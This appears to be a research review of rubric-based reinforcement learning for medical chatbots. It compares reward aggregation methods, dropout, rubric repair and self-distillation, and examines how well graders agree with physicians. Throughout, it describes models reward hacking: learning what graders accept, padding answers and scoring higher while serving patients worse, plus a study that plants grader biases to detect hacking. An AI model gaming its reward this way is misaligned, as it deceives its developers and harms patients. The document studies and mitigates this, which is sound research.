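| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

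Paraphrasing an answer changes each reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the summed reward, naming a rubric item adds 7.3 points and deleting the key recommendation barely lowers the score, so a model that did both would score higher.

Grouping removes the points an answer gains for naming an item, as expected from the theory. But it does not make the key recommendation count for more, since deleting it lowers the score by 0.8 points with groups and 0.9 without, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed that group and had no points left to lose. The test is therefore good evidence that summing the points gives too much credit for easy items, but weaker evidence that grouping protects the urgent ones.

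Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the sum by 22.7 points, much more than naming did. The training grader may have credited content that was only loosely related to the criteria, one of the errors Mahmoud and colleagues found in their graders. ProRubric does not remove this incentive. On 35 medical answers for which the team could compare placements at similar length, appending extra material raised the sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8.

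### Changing one thing at a time

The team then trained more versions of the 4B model, most of them with one change to the standard set-up.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
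| Sum, weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Length may partly explain the low appropriateness scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, and ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones yet scored almost 10 points higher. The paper's conclusion that length is not the cause goes a little too far, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning on a rubric reward, every version that scored above 45 on appropriateness wrote fewer than 5,000 characters on average.

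The KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the version it started from. A weak penalty reduced coverage and did little for appropriateness. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but it did so by limiting how much the model learned, and coverage rose only 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 under the standard reward.

The team tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into penalties. Appropriateness did not improve. Even so, the compensation theory could still be right. Tripling the weight should make a missed urgent point harder to make up for, but only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the critical ones would have raised their share of the positive points to about 38%, and the model could still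 have earned the other 62% elsewhere.

Changing the outside grader did not alter the overall pattern. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout, with 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 after standard training, and between 20 and 23 for the grouped criteria, the overall rating and ProRubric. Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training grader, made training look much more successful. It measured a coverage gain of 17.7 points, compared with 5.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a fall in appropriateness of 8.2 points, compared with 28.1.

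Before training, Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria. After standard training, this share rose to about 45%. The model seems to have learned, in part, what Doubao graders accept. A stricter grader helped in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, but this team did not repeat its training with one, so it can't say how much that would have helped here.

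Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the 4B model to imitate RubricHub's ready-made answers, raised its appropriateness to 66.3. The 8B model reached 75.6. The team infers that the rubric data does harm only when it is summed into a reward.

But the fine-tuned model was copying the judgement of a much stronger model. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each question and kept the one with the highest rubric score if it passed a threshold. The result does show that a weighted sum can be safe for choosing among a few good answers. It becomes harmful when hundreds of training steps push the score up.

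The fine-tuned 4B model matched ProRubric on HealthBench, 35.1 to 34.7, and scored almost 30 points higher on appropriateness, which weakens the case for choosing ProRubric.

In the remaining two rows of the table, only the aggregation changed. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall rating raised it to 36.7. Neither change reduced coverage. The overall rating also worked at the larger size, scoring 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. Gunjal and colleagues tried this overall rating in 2025 under the name implicit aggregation. It did slightly better than a sum in their work and in the study of heart questions.

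### Groups and failure clauses

ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics, goes further than grouping. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph and ends it with a failure clause, which names faults that cancel the credit for the whole group. The training grader then gives one verdict per group. For the person in the car accident, the 32 criteria became four groups:

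| Group | Weight | An answer fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Omits urgent medical evaluation or advice not to eat or drink, or treats the case as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless causes, does not explain how the two pains may be linked, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examinations | 36 | Does not describe the examinations, or omits CT scans of both regions |
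| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without repeating the main safety message |

The group scores are still added together, so points earned in one group can make up for points lost in another. An answer that treats the case as non-urgent loses 59 points but can earn the other 174, or 75% of the total. In this rubric, missing the emergency loses half as many points as a good list of causes earns.

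Answers also need more text to satisfy several of the clauses. It is more useful for an injured person to know that they should go to hospital than which parts of their body the hospital will scan, yet an answer that omits the scan details loses credit for a whole group. This may be one reason why ProRubric's answers remain three times as long as the untrained model's.

Every version of the method helped because the grader stopped scoring each small criterion separately, and the other details mattered less. Appropriateness was 34.5 when the team removed most of the failure clauses, 36.3 when an answer could earn partial credit for a group, and 36.9 when everything was in a single group. The single group had lower coverage, probably because all the answers in about two thirds of the sets received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The team does not claim that all-or-nothing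 credit is the best rule.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the results, which could have favoured the method. When Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, appropriateness was 38.1, compared with 39.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's groups with the same random seed, so any advantage was small.

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points that standard training loses, but its score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the model's score before rubric training. In the fever case, its reply was half as long and met both criteria. Judges without a rubric disagreed about its answers overall. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in 67% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

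### Medical knowledge on MedQA

The team also tested the models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical examinations.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Standard weighted sum | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| ProRubric | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.5 | 67.8 |

Standard training lowered the small model's score by a modest 2.6 points, but all three runs scored below the untrained model, at 61.2 to 63.5. The 8B model's score did not fall, although its appropriateness fell by more than half. It evidently kept its medical knowledge but became worse at presenting it to a patient.

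A developer would therefore not have detected the collapse from examination scores. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning produced the best appropriateness but the lowest examination scores at both model sizes.

### Is the sum to blame, or are penalties missing?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the reversal to rubrics that reward content and rarely penalise faults. Their medical rubrics also came from RubricHub, so both findings of worse answers rest on one collection. Li and colleagues deliberately gave RubricHub only positive weights. When they added criteria for pitfalls, with negative weights, their trained model's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to a grader that often misjudged negative criteria. They may be right, but HealthBench mostly rewards coverage, so the lower score does not show that the answers had become worse for patients.

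The best evidence on missing penalties comes from a side experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The team added one fixed criterion to every rubric: the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person who asked.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the extra criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
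| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the extra criterion while keeping the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping. Together, ProRubric and the extra criterion recovered 17.1 points, about 60% of the loss, without reducing coverage. So the two explanations are compatible, and each seems to account for roughly a third of the loss.

The estimate for the extra criterion is probably too high. The criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' consensus criteria, so a model trained on it is partly trained on what the test measures. It also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, which is at least a fifth of the original total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the training grader's negative verdicts on this criterion and judged more than half of them unwarranted.

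Results outside medicine suggest that the content of the rubric matters as well as the formula that combines its criteria. The team trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored all four subjects on the same four general criteria. After training on a weighted sum, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Science scores fell even though the science rubrics already contained penalties, and grouping those rubrics' criteria without rewording them recovered only about 3 points.

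### Why Baichuan-M2 may have escaped

Baichuan-M2 appears to be a counterexample. Baichuan also trained it on a weighted sum and reports a score of 91.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the same criteria as the appropriateness measure.

The two results are hard to compare because appropriateness scores depend heavily on the grader. The untrained 4B model scored 78.0 when graded by Doubao-lite, 54.1 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.7 by GPT-5.6-luna. Neither Baichuan's grader nor M2's Consensus score before rubric training is public, so a decline could have gone unnoticed.

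No physician scored the answers behind the collapse either. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached an agreement score of 0.62 on HealthBench's collection of physician verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and a published 0.71 for GPT-4.1. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, and those criteria are especially relevant to answers that have become four times as long. Because every model had the same grader, the ranking of the training methods is more reliable than the size of the collapse.

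If M2 did avoid the collapse, its larger size is not an obvious reason, because going from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters did not make the collapse less severe. A KL penalty can't be the reason either, because Baichuan removed it.

The rubrics are a more likely cause. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that machine-written criteria were too uniform, so clinical experts chose the criteria, including penalties, that suited each case. The rubric generator then learned from their choices. RubricHub's method pushes towards longer answers because, in its last step, a language model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional rather than excellent. Meeting those extra criteria does little to help a parent who asks about a fever.

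Baichuan also rewarded shorter answers once most answers in a group were good. The ByteDance runs penalized length too, but only from 4,096 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters, which was well above the average answer length after standard training. Finally, Baichuan fine-tuned M2 on 2 million worked examples, some of them medical, before it used any rubric reward. The ByteDance runs started from released 4B and 8B models that Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned for general use, and added no medical fine-tuning before the rubric reward. Baichuan's extra stage could have mattered as much as the rubrics, since supervised fine-tuning did well on appropriateness.

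## Which changes to training keep gains on outside tests?

Several methods try to keep scores on outside tests from falling while the training reward rises. ProRubric groups the criteria. Others drop criteria at random, link them to one another, repair or add to them, or remove the grader from training. Most of the measured gains on medical tests are a few points. The simplest method, Rubric Dropout, slows the decline in outside scores late in training, but stopping an ordinary run when its outside score peaks appears to work about as well.

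### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, first measured the decline. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, the model answered HealthBench Hard, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

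Like Baichuan, the team blames fixed rubrics. Many criteria also recur across questions, so a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" everywhere. Rubric Dropout therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three:

Reward = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets / weight of all kept criteria

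The grader still checks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout adds no grading cost. Evaluation uses every criterion.

The grader must use the same selection of criteria for all 16 answers to a question, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. In the earlier example of the man with the tight chest, avoiding the needless drug now counts as a positive criterion worth 6 points. Answer A urges emergency care and recommends no drug. If the selection leaves out the criterion about rest, A earns 16 of 21 points, or 0.76. If it leaves out the criterion about emergency care, A earns 6 of 14, or 0.43. With separate selections, two identical copies of A could get these different scores, and training would reinforce one copy and discourage the other.

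Sharing the selection also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

Dropout leaves the direction of training almost unchanged when averaged over many selections, but it adds noise, especially for answers that lead their group because of a single criterion. Suppose two answers each score 10 points above average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's stays between 3 and 7 about 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvements, though they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

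By the same argument, dropping criteria could be risky in medicine, where the one criterion that matters may be whether an answer urges emergency care. If answer A beats answer B only because of that criterion, B wins whenever the criterion is dropped. The team mentions a version that would never drop certain essential criteria, but has not tested it.

### What dropout gained

In this table, Claude assigns the outside score on HealthBench Hard, and GPT-4o-mini assigns the training reward on the full training rubrics. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

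| Model | Criteria dropped | Peak outside score | Late outside score | Late training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 27.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | About 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | About 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 19.8 | 16.3 | 97.2 |
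| Qwen3-1.7B | About 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | About 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 96.6 |

For the 8B model, dropping half the criteria kept about 2 points that ordinary training lost. It barely lowered the training reward, but a developer watching only that reward would have seen no reason to prefer it. When the team extended both runs to two full passes through the data, the run with dropped criteria stayed ahead, so dropping them had not merely delayed the decline by a few hundred steps. Dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest model.

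The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the 4B model, did not repeat. The first run scored 26.2 and a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. The two runs with the same settings differed by more than any medical gain in the table, and nearly every other setting had only one run.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. At 8B, dropout rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% all beat ordinary training by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and only 60% did worse. But all the comparisons use the same ordinary training run, so bad luck in that run would make every rate look better. The gains on science questions are larger, up to 7.0 points, which makes it more likely that dropout helps.

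The team also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers to a question differ most. The late score was 27.0, lower than with ordinary training.

Dropout leaves most of the grading errors in place. Late in ordinary 8B training, 40.4% of criteria were accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by Claude. With half the criteria dropped, the share was 37.2%.

### Near-duplicate criteria

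Dropping one criterion has little effect if another covers nearly the same thing. One RubricHub question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Of the 16 criteria in its rubric, one requires the answer to state that the injury becomes much less common after age 5, another requires it to explain that decline, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the point. If each of these three has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight.

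Block Dropout groups such criteria before training, using an embedding model to find those whose wording is similar enough to pass a threshold. During training, it keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the repeated point about age is left out about half the time.

With about half the criteria dropped, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout on medical questions at all three model sizes, by 0.8 points at 8B, 2.8 at 4B and 1.9 at 1.7B. The 1.7B result matters because ordinary dropout at that rate had gained nothing. The 4B result is weaker than it looks because each method was run twice and the 2.8 points come from comparing only the later runs. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, and ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, so the averages differ by less than a point.

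### Stopping early instead

Since peak scores are almost equal with and without dropout, a developer could keep the model from the peak of a run without dropout instead of using dropout. At every size, the medical run without dropout peaked above the late average of any dropout run. For the 8B model, its peak was 31.2, while the late averages were 30.1 with ordinary dropout and about 30.9 with Block Dropout.

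This comparison somewhat favours stopping early. Each peak is the best of about 30 evaluations and is scored on the same test used to pick it, so it includes some luck. A fairer comparison would choose the stopping point on one set of conversations and measure the score on another. Still, stopping the dropout run at its own peak would have added only 0.3 points at 8B.

Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but early stopping requires it only for occasional checks. A developer could use the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed to choose a stopping point without an outside grader.

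Another option is to detect reward hacking from the training records. Such detectors are hard to test because nobody normally knows when the hacking began. To address this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias. A second grader gives a bonus for a chosen quirk, such as particular words or self-praise, and the team tracks that bonus separately from the ordinary rubric score. This shows approximately when the hacking began, so the team can test a monitoring agent against that date. The model tended to find a quirk sooner when the quirk already appeared more often in good answers. Real graders have many biases at once, so a detector that works on one planted bias may still miss hacking that exploits a natural mixture.

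Stopping training at the peak also cannot recover what a model has already lost. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used different graders, most of the drop in scores on the physicians' shared criteria came within the first 50 steps, long before the peak near step 240 here. Yang and colleagues did not report scores on those criteria separately, so it is unclear whether dropout prevents this drop.

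### Credit that depends on other criteria

Dropout treats all criteria as interchangeable. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* instead reduces the credit for one criterion when the answer fails another on which it depends. Before training, a language model reads each question and rubric and marks three kinds of relation:

- If an answer misses a weak prerequisite, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit.
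- If it misses a strong prerequisite, the dependent criterion keeps 20%.
- If a condition for applying a criterion is absent, the criterion does not count. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caution might apply only when the answer gives medical advice.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for suggesting rest, with urging emergency care as a strong prerequisite. Answer B, which never mentions an emergency, would get only 20% of those points, or 0.6. If the grader is unsure and gives a 30% chance that an answer urges emergency care, suggesting rest earns 3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.3 points.

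The team trained on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 500. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 with the method and 56.7 with a plain sum, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.5 and 54.1. The gain held when GPT-4.1 replaced the original test grader. When the relations were randomly rearranged, the Qwen model scored 0.9 points lower than with the plain sum, so the choice of relations matters.

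Cancelling dependent credit completely scored 54.6, worse than the sum, likely in part because a single wrong verdict then cancels correct credit elsewhere. Writing the conditions into the criteria and keeping the sum is simpler, and recovered about half of the method's gain across medicine, law and writing.

The gains are more informative than the scores. A score of 62.9 is hard to believe as a measure of medical ability, because it would put a 7-billion-parameter model above o3, for which OpenAI published a score of 59.8. But the same physicians wrote both the training and test criteria, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would carry over to other rubrics.

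In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people who were not medical experts judged how well the answers fitted the rubrics. They preferred the new method to the sum in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties.

### Repairing rubrics before training

The methods above take the criteria as given. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rubric for gaps before training. A language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. For the man with the tight chest, the answer might urge him to go to hospital at once but tell him to drive himself. If the grader gives full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. A final check ensures that the revision lowers the bad answer's score without harming valid criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times per question.

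The team trained the models on 2,000 general questions, then tested them on HealthBench Hard. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, rising from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics, compared with 29.6 with unrepaired ones. Unlike several of the medical models described earlier, it also improved in communication quality, from 52.7 to 56.3.

These scores cannot be compared with other HealthBench Hard results because the team scored each of the five types of criterion separately, set negative scores to zero, and averaged the five scores with equal weight. Communication quality and instruction following together account for 12% of HealthBench's criteria but 40% of this average. Training lasted only about 47 updates. In the dropout experiment, the outside score was still rising at that point, so this test does not show whether repaired rubrics prevent a later decline.

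### Adding criteria during training

Fixing a rubric in advance requires guessing how a model will exploit it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria during training, based on the model's answers. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to a question, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. Baichuan-M3's dynamic rubrics are similar, but human experts check them.

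In the paper's example, a chemistry answer correctly explains how to test for carbon dioxide, then adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The original rubric gives it full marks. Comparing it with a more focused answer could produce a criterion that penalizes the digression, but it could also produce one that rewards extra content, and nobody checks which is better for the reader.

The team reports gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on general and science tests. It did not train on medical questions or report any medical results.

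### Training without a grader

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the grader from training. The method relies on the fact that a model scores higher when it sees the rubric, by 43 to 46 points on RubricHub's medical questions.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student gets only the question and writes one answer. The teacher, which never changes, gets the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. For the medical questions, this replaced about a million grading calls.

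The team compared this with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's training grader and GPT-5.4 to grade the test answers. Averaged over four models and two medical tests, the gains were 6.1 points for self-distillation and 5.9 for GRPO. But one of the tests used new RubricHub questions, with rubrics from the same source as the training. On HealthBench, the more independent test, GRPO gained more on average:

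| Model | HealthBench before training | After GRPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 34.2 | 37.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning version) | 39.6 | 41.4 | 42.2 |

The average gain was 4.8 points for GRPO and 3.4 for self-distillation, which did nothing for the 4B model.

The stronger argument for self-distillation is that it seems to produce fewer false claims than GRPO. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, a language model extracted and checked the medical claims in HealthBench answers. GRPO raised the number of claims per answer from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share that were false from 30.5% to 45.1%. Self-distillation raised both by less, to 25.8 claims and 35.1%. Removing the grader prevents the model from learning the grader's mistakes, but the teacher still follows a rubric that mostly rewards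 adding content.

### How well each remedy was tested

None of these studies had physicians compare medical answers from before and after training. The prerequisite method has the most repeated runs, but Rubric Dropout and self-distillation were tested more independently because neither used HealthBench's criteria in training.

| Remedy | Medical training questions | Training grader | Grader on the medical test | Repeated medical runs |
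|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout and Block Dropout | Yes | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Two per method, for the 4B model only |
| Prerequisite relations | Yes, from HealthBench | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, then GPT-4.1 | Three per setting |
| Repaired rubrics | No | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | None reported |
| Criteria added during training | No | GPT-4.1-mini | No medical test | No medical test |
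| Self-distillation | Yes | None | GPT-5.4 | Three, for Qwen2.5-7B only |

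## What have physicians and independent testers found?

Physicians have often checked rubrics and graders but have rarely judged how rubric training changes a model's answers. Independent tests rank Baichuan's M3 among the best open medical models but do not reproduce its lead over GPT-5.2 on HealthBench.

### Three kinds of expert validation

When a paper reports expert validation, it may mean that physicians wrote or rated the criteria, as two experts did for ConRub-Med. Physicians may instead have checked the grader by judging for themselves whether answers met each criterion, or read the trained model's answers and judged their quality. Only the last of these tests the answers directly, because sensible criteria and an accurate grader can still miss a fault that no criterion mentions. The physicians in the ScanBench baseline took the test themselves and did not assess M3, so their results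 are not expert validation in any of these senses.

Criteria written by physicians can also be wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for use in Japan, with physicians reviewing every criterion. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should include, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. Such defects seem fairly rare, since the team classed only 58 of the 1,022 final criteria as general improvements, about 20 of them medical corrections.

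A criterion written for one country can also be wrong in another. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, has a criterion that awards 9 points for giving the emergency number. After a plain translation into Japanese, the criterion still required Brazil's numbers, and all 54 answers from 18 models failed it. Once the criterion listed Japan's number, 48 of the same answers passed. For one of them, the total score rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

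### How well graders agree with physicians

The table below reports macro-F1. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on this measure when "met" and "not met" verdicts are equally common. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than the average physician, but only because physicians disagree with each other so often.

Results from later benchmarks are mixed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports the closest agreement, between a grader called the CEC Agent and physicians who had not helped write the rubrics. Hisada and colleagues use a similar measure, balanced F1.

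| Benchmark | Grader | Grader against physicians | Physicians against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ClinConsensus, by Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| LiveMedBench, by Yan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| JHealthBench-L, by Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | CEC Agent | 0.93 | 0.90 |

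On LiveMedBench, the grader does clearly worse than a second physician would, though the comparison covers only 292 criteria and two physicians. The Japanese result overstates how well the grader compares with physicians, because the grader's verdicts were compared with a final answer the team reached after discussing disagreements, while the physicians' figure compares their first verdicts, before any discussion. When the same grader judged the same answers against identical criteria a second time, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

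An agreement score does not show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A model trained with such a grader would have to state things that many doctors would accept as implied. The team also trained a small grader, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. It scored 0.83 on answers from models it had not seen in training, compared with 0.78 before this training. A developer who wants a cheap training grader might therefore do better to collect physicians' verdicts than to pay for a larger model.

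The physicians disagreed most about plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. Mahmoud and colleagues counted it as an error when the grader treated something implied as stated, but physicians might disagree about some of those cases too.

### Errors that correct grading does not catch

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers to test whether scoring with a rubric would reveal a medical error if the grader made no mistakes. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and kept the rest. The same grader scored both versions.

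Rubric scores often stayed the same when an error changed a fact. In one example, a dose 100 times too high made no visible difference to the score. Rubrics did best when a criterion checked the specific fact that the error had changed, and worst on errors that nobody could have foreseen when writing the rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. But the two reviewers assigned to each pair agreed only 69% of the time.

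In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested how much the rubric depends on criteria that check facts. They took 490 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one, and measured how often the rubric scored the correct answer higher, counting a tie as half. On the hardest pairs, the figure was 79%. Without the fact-checking criteria, it fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

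These results help explain why M3 scored slightly higher on HealthBench when Baichuan trained it without a factuality penalty. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against medical sources each caught more of the planted errors, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

### M3 on other people's benchmarks

Three outside groups have tested both M3 and GPT-5.2. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 public benchmarks and calculated each model's win rate, which reflects how often it beats the others. They report results separately for verifiable tasks, most of which have an answer key, and open-ended tasks, which language models grade.

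| Test | M3 | GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, reported by Baichuan | 65.1 | 63.3 | – |
| ClinConsensus (Zheng and colleagues) | 27.8 | 32.9 | – |
| LiveMedBench (Yan and colleagues) | 25.6 | 39.2 | 25.0 |
| Open-ended tasks, win rate (Warner and colleagues) | 56.8 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Verifiable tasks, win rate (Warner and colleagues) | 59.8 | 62.4 | 58.7 |

GPT-5.2 leads on all four outside measures. OpenAI models did some or all of the grading on three of them, which may have helped GPT-5.2, but it also leads on the verifiable tasks. M3 scores slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b, a general model about half its size.

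M3's best outside result is on ClinConsensus, where it came second of 11 models. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10. The threshold comes from doctors' own answers, which met 10.2 criteria on average. M3 beat two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which counts in its favor because the researchers work at Alibaba. However, the team dropped cases on which GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored well, which probably made the test harder for newer models from those three families than for M3.

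LiveMedBench is the better check for memorised questions. Yan and colleagues collect real cases from online medical communities every week and turn verified physicians' replies into about six criteria per case. On cases from January 2026, M3's score fell by 1.1 points, the smallest drop among the six models tested, while GPT-5.2's fell by 2.4 and GLM-4.5's by 6.3. M3's result therefore does not seem to depend on having seen the cases before. The team's model list gives the identifier of M3 Plus, so they may have tested that later version.

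The breakdown by type of criterion is surprising. An error here means missing a positive criterion or triggering a negative one.

| Type of criterion | M3 error rate | gpt-oss-120b error rate | GPT-5.2 error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.0% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Safety | 48.4% | 45.0% | 38.2% |
| Context awareness | 59.6% | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| Completeness | 64.0% | 55.2% | 49.6% |
| Communication quality | 67.0% | 57.2% | 50.4% |

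M3 does better than gpt-oss-120b only on accuracy. It falls behind here on completeness and context awareness, the areas where rubric training usually helps most on HealthBench. One possible reason is that covering what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for is a different skill from covering what a doctor told a particular patient. M3's fact checker may also have made it more accurate and less likely to add detail. The data cannot separate these explanations.

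Warner and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because they also tested the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which they identify as M3's base. M3 has a higher win rate on open-ended tasks (56.8, against 51.6 for the base model) and a slightly lower one on verifiable tasks (59.8 against 60.3). The open-ended set includes HealthBench, so part of that gain is on the benchmark Baichuan itself reports. The pattern resembles the smaller experiments, in which scores given by a language model rose and examination scores barely moved. But the differences between M3 and its base reflect all of M3's training, including its distillation from expert models.

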